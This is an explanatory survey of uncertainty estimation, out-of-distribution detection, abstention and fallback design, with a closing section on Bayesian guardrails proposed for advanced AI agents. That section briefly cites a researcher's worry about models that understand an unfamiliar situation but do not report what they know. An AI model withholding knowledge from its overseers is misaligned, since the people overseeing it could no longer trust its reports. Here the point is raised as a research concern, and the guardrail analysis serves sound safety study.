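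Willette, Lee and Hwang (2021), in *Improving Uncertainty Calibration via Prior Augmented Data*, train a second network to search for points near the data where the first is overconfident. At each such point, the first network incurs the penalty

$$\lambda(\tilde x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big),\qquad\lambda(\tilde x)=1-e^{-d(\tilde x)^2/2\ell^2},$$

where $p(y)$ is a prior over labels and $d(\tilde x)$ is the distance to the nearest training input. With $\ell=1$, the factor $\lambda$ is 0.12 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.99 at a distance of 3, so the network can stay confident where it has data. In regression, Willette and colleagues centre the label prior on the network's own prediction. The error bars therefore return to a fixed width, but the mean does not return to the prior mean.

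They tested the method on eight regression datasets, holding out whole clusters of data for testing. Across four base methods, it improved the likelihood in 21 of 32 comparisons and calibration in 22. It helped most where the base method had failed badly, but on one dataset it worsened the likelihood for all four. In classification, directly raising the entropy reduced accuracy, so they instead trained the network to divide its logits by a larger number at unfamiliar points.

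### Training on real outliers

For images and text, a designer can collect real examples of other things. *Outlier exposure*, a widely used method from 2018, adds a term that rewards an even split over the $C$ classes on these examples:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{out}}\Big[-\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^C\log p_\theta(c\mid x')\Big].$$

The cat-dog classifier's outlier loss on a picture of an aeroplane is 0.69 if it predicts 50 per cent cat and 2.31 if it predicts 99 per cent cat.

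Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, suggest that BNNs had performed worse than this method only because nobody had trained them on outliers. They tried four ways to do that. The simplest puts all outliers in an extra class. Another gives each outlier every label once, so the aeroplane appears in the training set once as a cat and once as a dog. The resulting log-likelihood, $\log p+\log(1-p)$, matches the outlier exposure term up to a constant factor. The other two label each outlier with an even split between the classes, using either one likelihood for all the data or a separate one for the outliers.

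The table gives the percentage of foreign images accepted at the usual 95 per cent threshold, averaged over six test sets:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 52.4 | 81.0 |
| Laplace approximation | 53.6 | 81.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 32.3 | 73.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 22.8 | 54.0 |
| Laplace, every label for each outlier | 23.3 | 53.9 |
| Laplace, extra class | 20.1 | 47.4 |
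| Deep ensemble, extra class | 17.0 | 44.4 |

The outliers account for most of the improvement. Without them, the Laplace approximation was no better than a single network, and with them it roughly matched outlier exposure. But the Bayesian versions were generally better calibrated than outlier exposure on corrupted images.

Training a BNN on outliers labelled as evenly split between two classes can also change the kind of uncertainty it expresses. If the likelihood includes thousands of these outlier images, the posterior will favour networks that all predict one half for similar images. A detector based on mutual information, which measures disagreement among the networks, could then miss them.

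Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure on a network trained with CIFAR-10 and other photographs. The network detected most types of foreign image better than it had without outlier exposure, but not handwritten digits, which look little like photographs. Its accuracy on images with covariate shift fell by more than 10 per cent. Ordinary tests may not reveal such a loss. In Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on familiar CIFAR-10 images only from 94.8 to 94.6 per cent.

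### Letting uncertainty grow with distance

Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, make the prior wider for inputs further from the training data:

$$p(w\mid x_*)=\mathcal N\big(0,(\sigma_0+d(x_*))^2I\big),\qquad d(x_*)=e^{\phi}\min_i\lVert h(x_*)-h(x_i)\rVert.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the network's last hidden layer, and $\phi$ controls how quickly the prior widens. Data-aligned priors such as EmpCov are instead narrower along directions in which the training inputs did not vary.

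The distance is zero at every training input, so training uses the ordinary prior. For a new input, the method reweights the networks it has already sampled in proportion to

$$\exp\!\Big[\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2\Big(\frac1{\sigma_0^2}-\frac1{(\sigma_0+d)^2}\Big)\Big],$$

which favours networks with large weights. Take $\sigma_0=d=1$ and two samples with $\lVert w\rVert^2$ equal to 100 and 110. The second counts more than 40 times as much as the first, so a single sample can dominate the average in a large network. Detommaso and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reweighting can be unstable. It also can't create disagreement: if every sampled network is at least 95 per cent sure that the aeroplane is a cat, so is any weighted average of them.

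They set $\phi$ by choosing inputs on which the model should be uncertain and making its predictions there as close as possible to an even split. If they have no OOD examples, they use validation images that the model misclassifies, which tend to lie further from the training data.

The distance-aware prior raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits from 0.703 to 0.997 in a network trained on pictures of clothing, but lowered the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.967 to 0.952 in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Detommaso and colleagues conclude that the method helps most where the original model is overconfident.

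A related design replaces the last layer with a GP on the network's features. With a squared-exponential kernel, the model reverts to its prior when the features of a new input are far from the features of all training inputs. A well-known example from 2020, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), approximates the GP with a finite set of random waves.

The weakness of this design is *feature collapse*, in which a network maps different inputs to the same features. A classifier that tells cats from dogs only by their ears may give a fox the same features as a cat. The distance between them is then zero, so the GP's prediction is as certain for the fox as for the cat. Li and colleagues' network had this problem, since it learned nearly the same features for dogs as for cats.

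SNGP and similar methods try to prevent collapse by requiring the features to roughly preserve distances:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert,\qquad L_1>0.$$

Residual layers, which compute $x+g(x)$, make this possible. If $g$ changes by at most $c<1$ times the change in its input, the layer preserves at least a fraction $1-c$ of the distance between any two inputs. Spectral normalisation keeps $c$ small by limiting how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. But the guarantee weakens with depth. Ten layers may preserve only 0.1 per cent of the original distance if $c=0.5$, and only a ten-billionth if $c=0.9$.

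Even preserving distances between inputs perfectly would not be enough for images, because distance between pixels is a poor measure of resemblance. Useful features have to stay the same when the background or lighting changes, while preserving the differences that mark a new kind of object. The labels "cat" and "dog" do not specify which differences those are.

### Random functions and priors over outputs

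*Randomised prior functions* create disagreement by giving each member of an ensemble a fixed random function $p_k$, which training never changes:

$$f_k(x)=g_k(x)+\beta\,p_k(x).$$

Training adjusts only $g_k$, which learns to correct the random function wherever there are labels. Elsewhere, the members may keep their random differences.

In a linear model with Gaussian noise, this can give exact posterior samples. Take the earlier model $f(x)=wx$ with a standard Gaussian prior, one observation $y=2$ at $x=1$, and noise variance 0.01. Each member draws a weight $w_0$ from the prior and a noisy copy $\tilde y$ of the label, then finds the correction $\delta$ that minimises

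$$\frac{(\tilde y-w_0-\delta)^2}{0.01}+\delta^2.$$

The final weight is $w_0+\delta=(0.01w_0+\tilde y)/1.01$. Over many members, its mean is 1.98 and its variance is 1/101, exactly as in the posterior.

The method also inherits the prior's weaknesses. Each member of this linear ensemble applies what it learned to every input, just as exact inference does. With neural networks, the method is also no longer exact, because the trained part may cancel the random part outside the data. The choice of random function matters too, since random waves can keep the ensemble uncertain where random ReLU networks do not, as in the earlier experiments on gaps between clusters.

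*Function-space inference* states the desired prior over outputs directly and compares the network with it at a chosen set of inputs $\tilde X$:

$$\sum_i\mathbb E_q\big[\log p(y_i\mid f(x_i))\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f(\tilde X))\,\Vert\,p(f(\tilde X))\big).$$

Unlike a noise contrastive prior, this objective can also constrain how outputs at different inputs vary together, so a designer can use it to favor smooth or periodic functions. However, the constraint applies directly only at the points the designer includes, as with the context points in *FSP-Laplace*.

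Willette and colleagues included a function-space BNN with a GP prior in their regression tests. By average likelihood, it beat an ordinary deep ensemble on five of the eight datasets. Against a deep ensemble trained with their generated points, it won on four and lost on four. The scores varied widely between test splits, so the results give no clear reason to prefer either approach.

### A class for "none of these"

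An extra class lets the classifier say that an aeroplane is neither a cat nor a dog, so it no longer has to express its doubt through an even split. But ordinary training gives no guarantee that the network will choose this class far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* introduces PreLoad, which changes the formula for the extra logit. If $G(x)$ is the vector of final features, the logits are

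$$z_c=w_c^\top G(x)+b_c,\qquad z_{\text{none}}=w_{\text{none}}^\top G(x)^2+b_{\text{none}}.$$

The square applies to each feature separately, and every entry of $w_{\text{none}}$ is positive. As a ReLU network's input moves outwards, its features usually grow in proportion to the distance. The ordinary logits then grow linearly and the extra class's logit grows quadratically, so the extra class gets the highest probability in almost every direction. With the cubic-variance extension, the predicted probabilities instead approach an even split over the original classes.

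The theorem does not specify how far out this happens. Suppose there is a single feature $a$, with a logit of $10a$ for "cat" and an extra logit of $0.01a^2-5$. At $a=10$ the logits are 100 and −4, and the extra class takes over only when $a$ passes 1,000. The squared term also does not help with the many unfamiliar images that produce weak features. At $a=0$, the extra logit is −5 and the logit for "cat" is 0, so the classifier would still choose "cat". Detecting such images depends on what the network learned from its outlier training set.

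The following results are for CIFAR-10 and again give the percentage of foreign inputs accepted. The first column is for random noise multiplied by 10,000, and the second is an average over six other test sets. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits Gaussians to the network's features and uses their density as the score.

| Method | Scaled noise | Other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 100 | 51.1 |
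| DDU | 0 | 38.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary extra class | 20 | 5.7 |
| PreLoad | 0 | 6.0 |

PreLoad was the only method that did well in both columns. The ordinary extra class was just as good on the other test sets, but its 20 per cent on scaled noise probably comes from one complete failure in five training runs. It was also less well calibrated than outlier exposure on corrupted photographs, possibly because it assigned them to "none". DDU was perfect on distant inputs but missed many of the more realistic images.

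Newer results do not yet give a clear ranking. Slavutsky and Blei's 2025 method is designed to improve accuracy under shift rather than to detect new classes. The credal methods that did best on near-OOD images in Hofman and colleagues' 2026 benchmark were tested on a different task from PreLoad, so their scores do not show whether they would beat it.

### Choosing where "outside" is

A common objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose in advance what counts as outside the data. Li and colleagues demonstrated this problem by training a network on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an added "none" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign, since they resemble cups, but did not reliably do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

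Bayes' rule explains why this choice is unavoidable:

$$\frac{P(\text{out}\mid x)}{P(\text{in}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{out})}{p(x\mid\text{in})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{out})}{P(\text{in})}.$$

The density of the training data provides only $p(x\mid\text{in})$. In an example by Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian centred at 0, and foreign inputs follow a Gaussian of the same width centred at 2. The points 3 and −3 are equally rare among familiar inputs. But the ratio of foreign to familiar density is about 55 at 3 and 0.0003 at −3, so only the point at 3 is good evidence of a foreign input. A designer who expected foreign inputs to the left of 0 would conclude the opposite.

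Kristiadi and colleagues tested how much the choice of outliers matters by replacing real photographs with scrambled and blurred training images. For CIFAR-10, their Laplace approximation with an extra class accepted 26.4 per cent of foreign images with these artificial outliers, compared with 20.1 per cent with real photographs and 53.6 per cent without outliers. Crude outliers can also make a network accept more foreign images. For a network trained on house numbers, the version that labelled each outlier as equally likely to belong to every class, and used one likelihood for all the data, accepted 93.7 per cent of foreign images, compared with 17.1 per cent for the plain Laplace approximation.

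Training without outliers still requires assumptions about unfamiliar inputs. A distance-aware prior needs a measure of distance, and a standard ReLU network has a built-in way of extrapolating, even if nobody chose it for safety. The objection therefore rules out a general guarantee, but outlier training can still be useful where designers can list the likely surprises. For example, a clinic that reads chest X-rays could collect scans of other body parts, whereas a self-driving car will keep meeting new kinds of object, as Li and colleagues point out. In both cases, a fair test needs types of outlier that the designers did not use for training or tuning.

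## Abstaining and falling back in deployed systems

A network's uncertainty on an unfamiliar input prevents harm only if another part of the system responds to it, usually by comparing the uncertainty with a threshold. If the uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the system can hand the input to a person, switch to a simpler controller or refuse to answer. The cat-dog classifier, for example, could pass the picture of an aeroplane to a human moderator.

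### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let a right answer earn $R$, a wrong answer lose $L$, and abstaining earn $A$. If $p$ is the probability that the system's answer is right, answering is the better choice when

$$pR-(1-p)L>A,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{A+L}{R+L}.$$

*Answer or Defer?* (2026) notes that Chow's "reject option" formalised this trade-off between errors and abstentions. The abstention experiment by Kang and colleagues gave rewards of +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With these rewards, the formula gives the threshold of 0.8 mentioned earlier.

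Two of the limits calculated earlier for Gaussian ReLU classifiers lie on either side of this threshold. The system answers at a confidence of 0.83, where the expected reward for answering is 0.15, and abstains at 0.63, where it is −0.85. Proving that confidence stays below 100 per cent far from the data therefore does not prove that the system will abstain there.

The threshold depends on the penalties. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 instead of 4, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the system abstains at 0.83 too. If the penalty for a wrong answer stays at 4 but abstaining has a penalty of 0.5, because a person has to look at the picture, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

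The formula also assumes that $p$ matches how often the answer is right. If the classifier labels 1,000 aeroplanes with confidence 0.83, the expected total reward is 150, but the actual total is −4,000 because every label is wrong. A higher threshold would help only if the classifier gives the aeroplanes lower confidence than most of the cats and dogs.

### A prior that leads to the wrong action

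Returning to the prior is safe only if the action that follows from the prior is safe. For example, a delivery robot can stop or carry on when there may be a hazard ahead. Stopping has a loss of 1, carrying on into a hazard has a loss of 50, and 1 per cent of the training cases contained a hazard. If the probability of a hazard is $h$, the expected loss from carrying on is $50h$, so the robot should stop when $h$ is above 2 per cent.

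Suppose the model's predicted probability of a hazard returns to 1 per cent on unfamiliar inputs, either because the designer centred the prior there or because an ordinary network drifted to the training average. The expected cost of carrying on is then 0.5, which is less than the cost of 1 for stopping, so the robot carries on. If 10 per cent of unfamiliar cases are in fact hazardous, carrying on costs 5 per case on average.

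Disagreement between posterior samples does not affect the decision, because the expected loss depends only on the average prediction. The average probability of a hazard is 1 per cent if every sampled network predicts 1 per cent, and also if one network in a hundred predicts 100 per cent and the rest predict 0 per cent. A designer who wants the robot to stop in the second case needs a separate rule based on disagreement.

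An even split would make this robot stop, since 50 per cent is far above the 2 per cent threshold. The threshold is that low only because stopping does little harm. On a motorway, an abrupt stop might have a loss of 30, which would raise the threshold to 60 per cent, so a vehicle with an even split would keep driving.

If the designer knows that hazards are ten times as common among unfamiliar inputs, Bayes' rule can correct the predictions. An increase in the hazard rate from 1 to 10 per cent multiplies the odds of a hazard by 11, so the robot should stop whenever the uncorrected prediction is above about 0.19 per cent. This correction is exact only if hazards have become more frequent without looking any different, which is doubtful for unfamiliar inputs.

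A separate detector could instead stop the robot on every input that seems unfamiliar. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common such inputs are. Take the earlier detector that flags 40 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and 5 per cent of familiar ones, and assume that 1 per cent of the familiar inputs it flags are hazardous:

| Unfamiliar inputs per 100,000 | Inputs flagged | Hazards among them | Cost of stopping | Harm avoided |
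|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,035 | 54 | 5,035 | About 2,700 |
| 10,000 | 8,500 | 445 | 8,500 | 22,250 |

In the first row, the robot would do better to ignore the detector. The same detector more than pays for itself in the second.

### The links in a safety case

Engineers often justify a critical system with a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by documents and test results, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe it as the most widely used approach for deciding when a system is safe enough. A safety case that relies on a model's caution has to support four claims, and each can fail separately:

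| Claim | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The model recognises the input as unfamiliar | A fox produces the same features as a cat |
| Its uncertainty rises enough | The sampled networks all extrapolate in the same way |
| The threshold is right | A confidence of 0.83 passes a threshold of 0.8 |
| The fallback is safe | A car stops in the fast lane of a motorway |

A good detection score supports only part of the argument for the safeguard. If each of the four claims in that argument holds in 90 per cent of the cases where the previous ones hold, the safeguard works in only 66 per cent of cases.

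*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines controlled by AI, warns that a shared sensing, model or timing failure can disable both the check on an action and the fallback. A dirty camera, for example, could keep a car from detecting a pedestrian and from finding a safe place to stop. The survey therefore recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually. The response also has to come early enough to prevent harm, such as before a robot drops what it is carrying.

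Detecting an unfamiliar input differs from detecting that the system has left its *operational design domain*, the conditions for which its makers designed it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a detector of traffic signs for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the detector may not have learned the rare sign if only a few training images showed it. A monitor that checks the car's location and the weather would not flag the rare sign.

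Engineers can combine a test for unfamiliar inputs with a test for uncertain actions. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes an alarm that sounds only when a robot's observations are unfamiliar and its neural network's choice of action is also uncertain. This rule predicted 91 per cent of failures and avoided many false alarms when the robot succeeded despite unfamiliar surroundings. Sounding the alarm when either condition held caught more failures but raised more false alarms. The paper suggests this more sensitive rule where a failure could endanger people. Setting a threshold involves the same trade-off between missed failures and false alarms.

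### Sending eye scans to a clinician

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), Wundram and Baumgartner tested deferral on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3 per cent of which showed the eye disease glaucoma. They compared five ways of deferring the most uncertain images with two methods that learn during training when to defer. A method works well if, as it defers more images, accuracy on the rest rises. They averaged the accuracy on healthy eyes with the accuracy on diseased eyes, because a model that called every eye healthy would otherwise be about 97 per cent accurate.

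The BNN detected only 39 per cent of glaucoma cases before it deferred any images. SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through during training, detected 70.5 per cent. Both became more accurate as they deferred more images, and they were the only methods that still worked as intended when the researchers added noise to the photographs. Monte Carlo dropout became less accurate with more deferral even on ordinary images. The two learned methods worked at first, but their performance declined once they deferred about 15 and 40 per cent of images respectively.

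The BNN's uncertainty was nevertheless hard to use. Its values were so small that the researchers would have had to adjust the deferral threshold in the fourth or fifth decimal place. With some methods, a slight change in the threshold deferred every image. An engineer could avoid working with such small numbers by setting the threshold to defer, say, the most uncertain 20 per cent of validation images. But the same threshold might not defer 20 per cent of images at another clinic.

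Wundram and Baumgartner also tested the models on photographs from a camera that the main dataset did not include. No model classified these acceptably, so the researchers considered it meaningless to study deferral on them. Yet a safeguard would matter most in this case, because the right response would have been to send every photograph to a clinician. The study does not show whether any of the methods would have done so.

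### Falling back on older physics in a climate model

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are too large to contain individual thunderstorms, so they rely on simplified formulas for the effects of storms. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, trained a network to replace such formulas, using data from one climate model, and then installed it in another. They also trained the network to predict its own error. Where the predicted error is high, the climate model relies more on the conventional formulas:

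$$\text{output}=\lambda\,\text{network}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{conventional}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on the predicted error's percentile among the errors predicted on validation data. In the setting analysed most closely, $\lambda$ is 1 up to the 10th percentile and falls linearly to 0 at the 60th. A predicted error at the 35th percentile therefore gives each method half the weight.

In one-year simulations, the mixture matched observed rainfall better than either method alone. The typical error in average rainfall at each latitude was 0.387 millimetres a day, compared with 0.491 for the conventional formulas and 0.600 for a network alone. These figures probably overstate the benefit of falling back, because Heuer and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest error on this measure and trained only the mixture's network to respect physical conservation laws.

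The safeguard also intervened less than expected from its settings. The network's average weight would have been 0.35 on data like the validation set, but it was 0.67 in the new climate model. The network was therefore predicting smaller errors in an unfamiliar model than in its original one. Heuer and colleagues take this as a sign of a considerable shift in the inputs. The threshold set on familiar data thus did not control how often the fallback took over. The smaller predicted errors do not prove overconfidence, since the weather in the new model may be easier to predict.

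Heuer and colleagues acknowledge that a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs might be more reliable than the network's estimate of its own error. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (2022) had tested such a detector in a conventional climate model corrected by a network. The detector switched the corrections off whenever the state of the atmosphere looked unlike the training data. This stabilised the simulations and, over a year, gave better temperature and rainfall predictions than the conventional model with no corrections or with constant ones.

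### When the fallback is a person

People may behave differently when they know that a model has declined to answer, whereas a conventional formula gives the same result either way. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the model predicted each condition separately.

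Every clinician treated three patients without the model and then six with it. One group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other, the researchers withheld every wrong prediction along with a few correct ones and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. They used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the experiment tested the fallback under a nearly perfect detector. The results below are for the conditions where the model's prediction was one that the detector would withhold:

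| Setting | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions returned unneeded treatments to about their original level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or focused more on the conditions for which they saw a prediction. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood what a deferral meant.

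The rise in missed treatments from 31 to 42 per cent was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62 to 55 per cent was not. Clinicians always assessed the patients without the model first, so tiredness may have contributed to both changes. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. Training might help, although the study was too small to show that the two groups differed.

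A common way to estimate the benefit of deferral is to combine the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps with the accuracy of people working alone on the rest. For the withheld predictions in this experiment, that method would have used 62 per cent accuracy and a 31 per cent rate of missed treatments, so it would not have shown the harm. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), which cites the study, concludes that deferral moves errors elsewhere instead of removing them. It also cites evidence that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions if the model's calibration differs between conditions, even when the average calibration error looks small.

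Language models that can decline to answer may do so too rarely to test the fallback. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators reviewed 49 altered medical questions and judged that a clinician would defer or ask for more information on 38 of them. The model abstained on only 5 of those 38 and answered the other 33. It also abstained on 2 of the remaining 11 questions, so 5 of its 7 abstentions matched the annotators' judgment.

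### What the rules ask of manufacturers

Rules for automated vehicles deal most directly with operation outside the intended domain. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated driving systems. In the original version's application form, manufacturers must explain how the design keeps the vehicle safe when conditions exceed the operational design domain. They must also describe their fallback strategy and the conditions that trigger a request to a human operator. Manufacturers may choose the signal, which could come from a rain sensor, a map or a network's uncertainty.

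The main fallback in the regulation is a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop. An operator in the vehicle or at a remote site may request it but may not drive, so the automated system has to carry it out. If the system needs to stop because it cannot interpret its camera images, it may have to use the same cameras to find a stopping place. *Physical AI* describes this kind of shared failure.

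A different part of the regulation covers unfamiliar objects inside the domain, such as the rare traffic sign. It defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from causes that include missed detections and disturbances such as fog. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss a missed sign by pointing out that the car was on an approved road in good weather.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case. A system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must monitor and report its performance after deployment (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). This monitoring could show how often vehicles meet unfamiliar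 inputs and whether the fallback works, neither of which a manufacturer can fully establish in advance.

The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft of these rules also emphasised defining the operational design domain. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment proposed in June that would have manufacturers describe how a system responds to failures. Possible responses include fallback operation, redundancy and diversity of systems. Diversity helps because a fallback with different sensors or software is less likely to fail together with the main system.

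Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Developers may achieve this with backup or fail-safe plans. Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries". Engineers can set such boundaries for temperature, speed or location, but not easily for photographs, because nobody can list in advance every kind of object a camera might record.

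## Bayesian caution in proposals for safer advanced AI

Nobody can list in advance every harmful action that a very capable AI system might consider, so engineers cannot forbid them all. Some researchers propose using Bayesian inference to make such a system cautious. The system would keep many explanations of its data, each with a posterior probability, and avoid an action if plausible explanations disagree about whether that action is safe.

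Researchers disagree about whether the Bayesian part would help. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed checking an AI system against a mathematical model of the world and a definition of acceptable effects. In a forum discussion of the paper, co-author Joar Skalse called the ability to handle unfamiliar situations a core advantage of Bayesian methods. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that a posterior over neural networks would resemble an ordinary ensemble and share its spurious correlations. He was more worried about models that understand an unfamiliar situation but do not report what they know. How much these objections matter depends on how the proposed systems would use their explanations.

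### When the average hides a warning

Suppose an AI agent is considering a software patch, and two explanations fit everything it has observed. The first has a posterior weight of 0.98 and gives the patch a 0.001 probability of causing harm. The second has a weight of 0.02 and puts that probability at 0.9. The posterior average is

$$0.98\times0.001+0.02\times0.9\approx0.019.$$

A guardrail that blocks any action with an estimated probability of harm above 0.05 would allow the patch. If the guardrail instead used the worst case over both explanations, its estimate would be 0.9 and it would block the patch.

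If the weights are accurate, so is the average, and about 19 in 1,000 such patches would cause harm. A designer who finds that too risky can lower the limit. The worst case is more useful when the designer does not trust the weights. For example, if the second explanation should have had a weight of 0.1, the average would be 0.091, nearly five times as high.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

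Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, built an idealised reinforcement learning agent around the worst case. Its explanations are world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow each action. The agent ranks them by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over this set $\mathcal M^\beta$:

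$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi.$$

Here $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ in world-model $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose installing the patch has a value of 0.9 under the first explanation and 0 under the second, while leaving the software alone has a value of 0.6 under both. With $\beta=0.99$ the set contains both explanations, so the agent leaves the software alone. With $\beta=0.95$ the set contains only the first explanation, so the agent ignores the warning and installs the patch.

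Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so the agent can ask a mentor to choose the action. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates the value $X$ of acting as the mentor would. It asks if $X$ exceeds its worst-case value $Y$ by more than a random positive amount, or if $Y$ is zero. If $X=0.8$, $Y=0.6$ and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, it asks 10 per cent of the time.

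Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true world-model $\mu$. The proof uses an altered copy of $\mu$ in which nothing changes until $E$ happens and every reward is zero afterwards. The constant $c_E$ is the copy's prior weight divided by that of $\mu$. Until $E$ happens, the copy predicts the data exactly as well as the truth, so no amount of data can lower its relative weight. (The weights on always-black pixels kept their prior for a similar reason.) While the copy remains in the set, any plan that would cause $E$ has a worst-case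 value of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or asks the mentor.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.001$, reducing the chance of failure to 1 per cent takes $\beta=0.9999999$. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the mentor choose actions for a long period before the agent takes over could raise the weight of the true world-model, which would lower the required $\beta$.

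The theorem also covers beneficial events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would avoid producing the first cure for a disease, just as it would avoid causing a new kind of disaster, unless the mentor took the decisive step. The proof requires the true world-model to be among those the agent considers, so in practice the agent must consider an enormous set. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when the set of world-models is very simple. They prove theorems but report no experiments on a working agent.

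### Bounding the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has developed a related approach to AI guardrails. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he writes that humanity cannot risk a superintelligent AI making confidently wrong predictions about harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a posterior over explanations could give an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

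Their first rule is for independent observations from a fixed distribution. Let $h_\tau$ be the probability of harm under explanation $\tau$. The guardrail finds the explanation $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior weight and harm, $P(\tau\mid\mathcal D)\,h_\tau$, and uses $h_{\tilde\tau}$ as its estimate. By definition, this product is at least as large for $\tilde\tau$ as for the true explanation $\tau^*$:

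$$P(\tilde\tau\mid\mathcal D)\,h_{\tilde\tau}\ \ge\ P(\tau^*\mid\mathcal D)\,h_{\tau^*}.$$

With enough data, the true explanation has the largest posterior weight, so the inequality can hold only if $h_{\tilde\tau}\ge h_{\tau^*}$, which means the estimate is at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. In the patch example, the rule selects the second explanation because 0.018 is larger than 0.00098. If that explanation's weight were 0.001 instead of 0.02, the rule would select the first and allow the patch, even if the second were true.

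An agent's own actions affect what it observes, so its data are not independent. For this case, the guardrail ranks explanations by posterior weight. An explanation counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm in this plausible set. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

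$$\alpha<\delta\,P(\tau^*),$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight of the true explanation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate never falls below the true risk, at any time or for any action. For the patch, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Estimated probability of harm | Decision at a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.019 | Allow |
| Largest product of weight and harm | 0.9 | Block |
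| Worst plausible case, $\alpha=0.01$ | 0.9 | Block |
| Worst plausible case, $\alpha=0.05$ | 0.001 | Allow |

If the true explanation had a prior weight of 0.1, a 95 per cent guarantee would require $\alpha$ below 0.005, so the plausible set would include the second explanation. With a prior weight of one in a million, $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.00000005. The set could then contain a vast number of explanations, any one of which could block an action.

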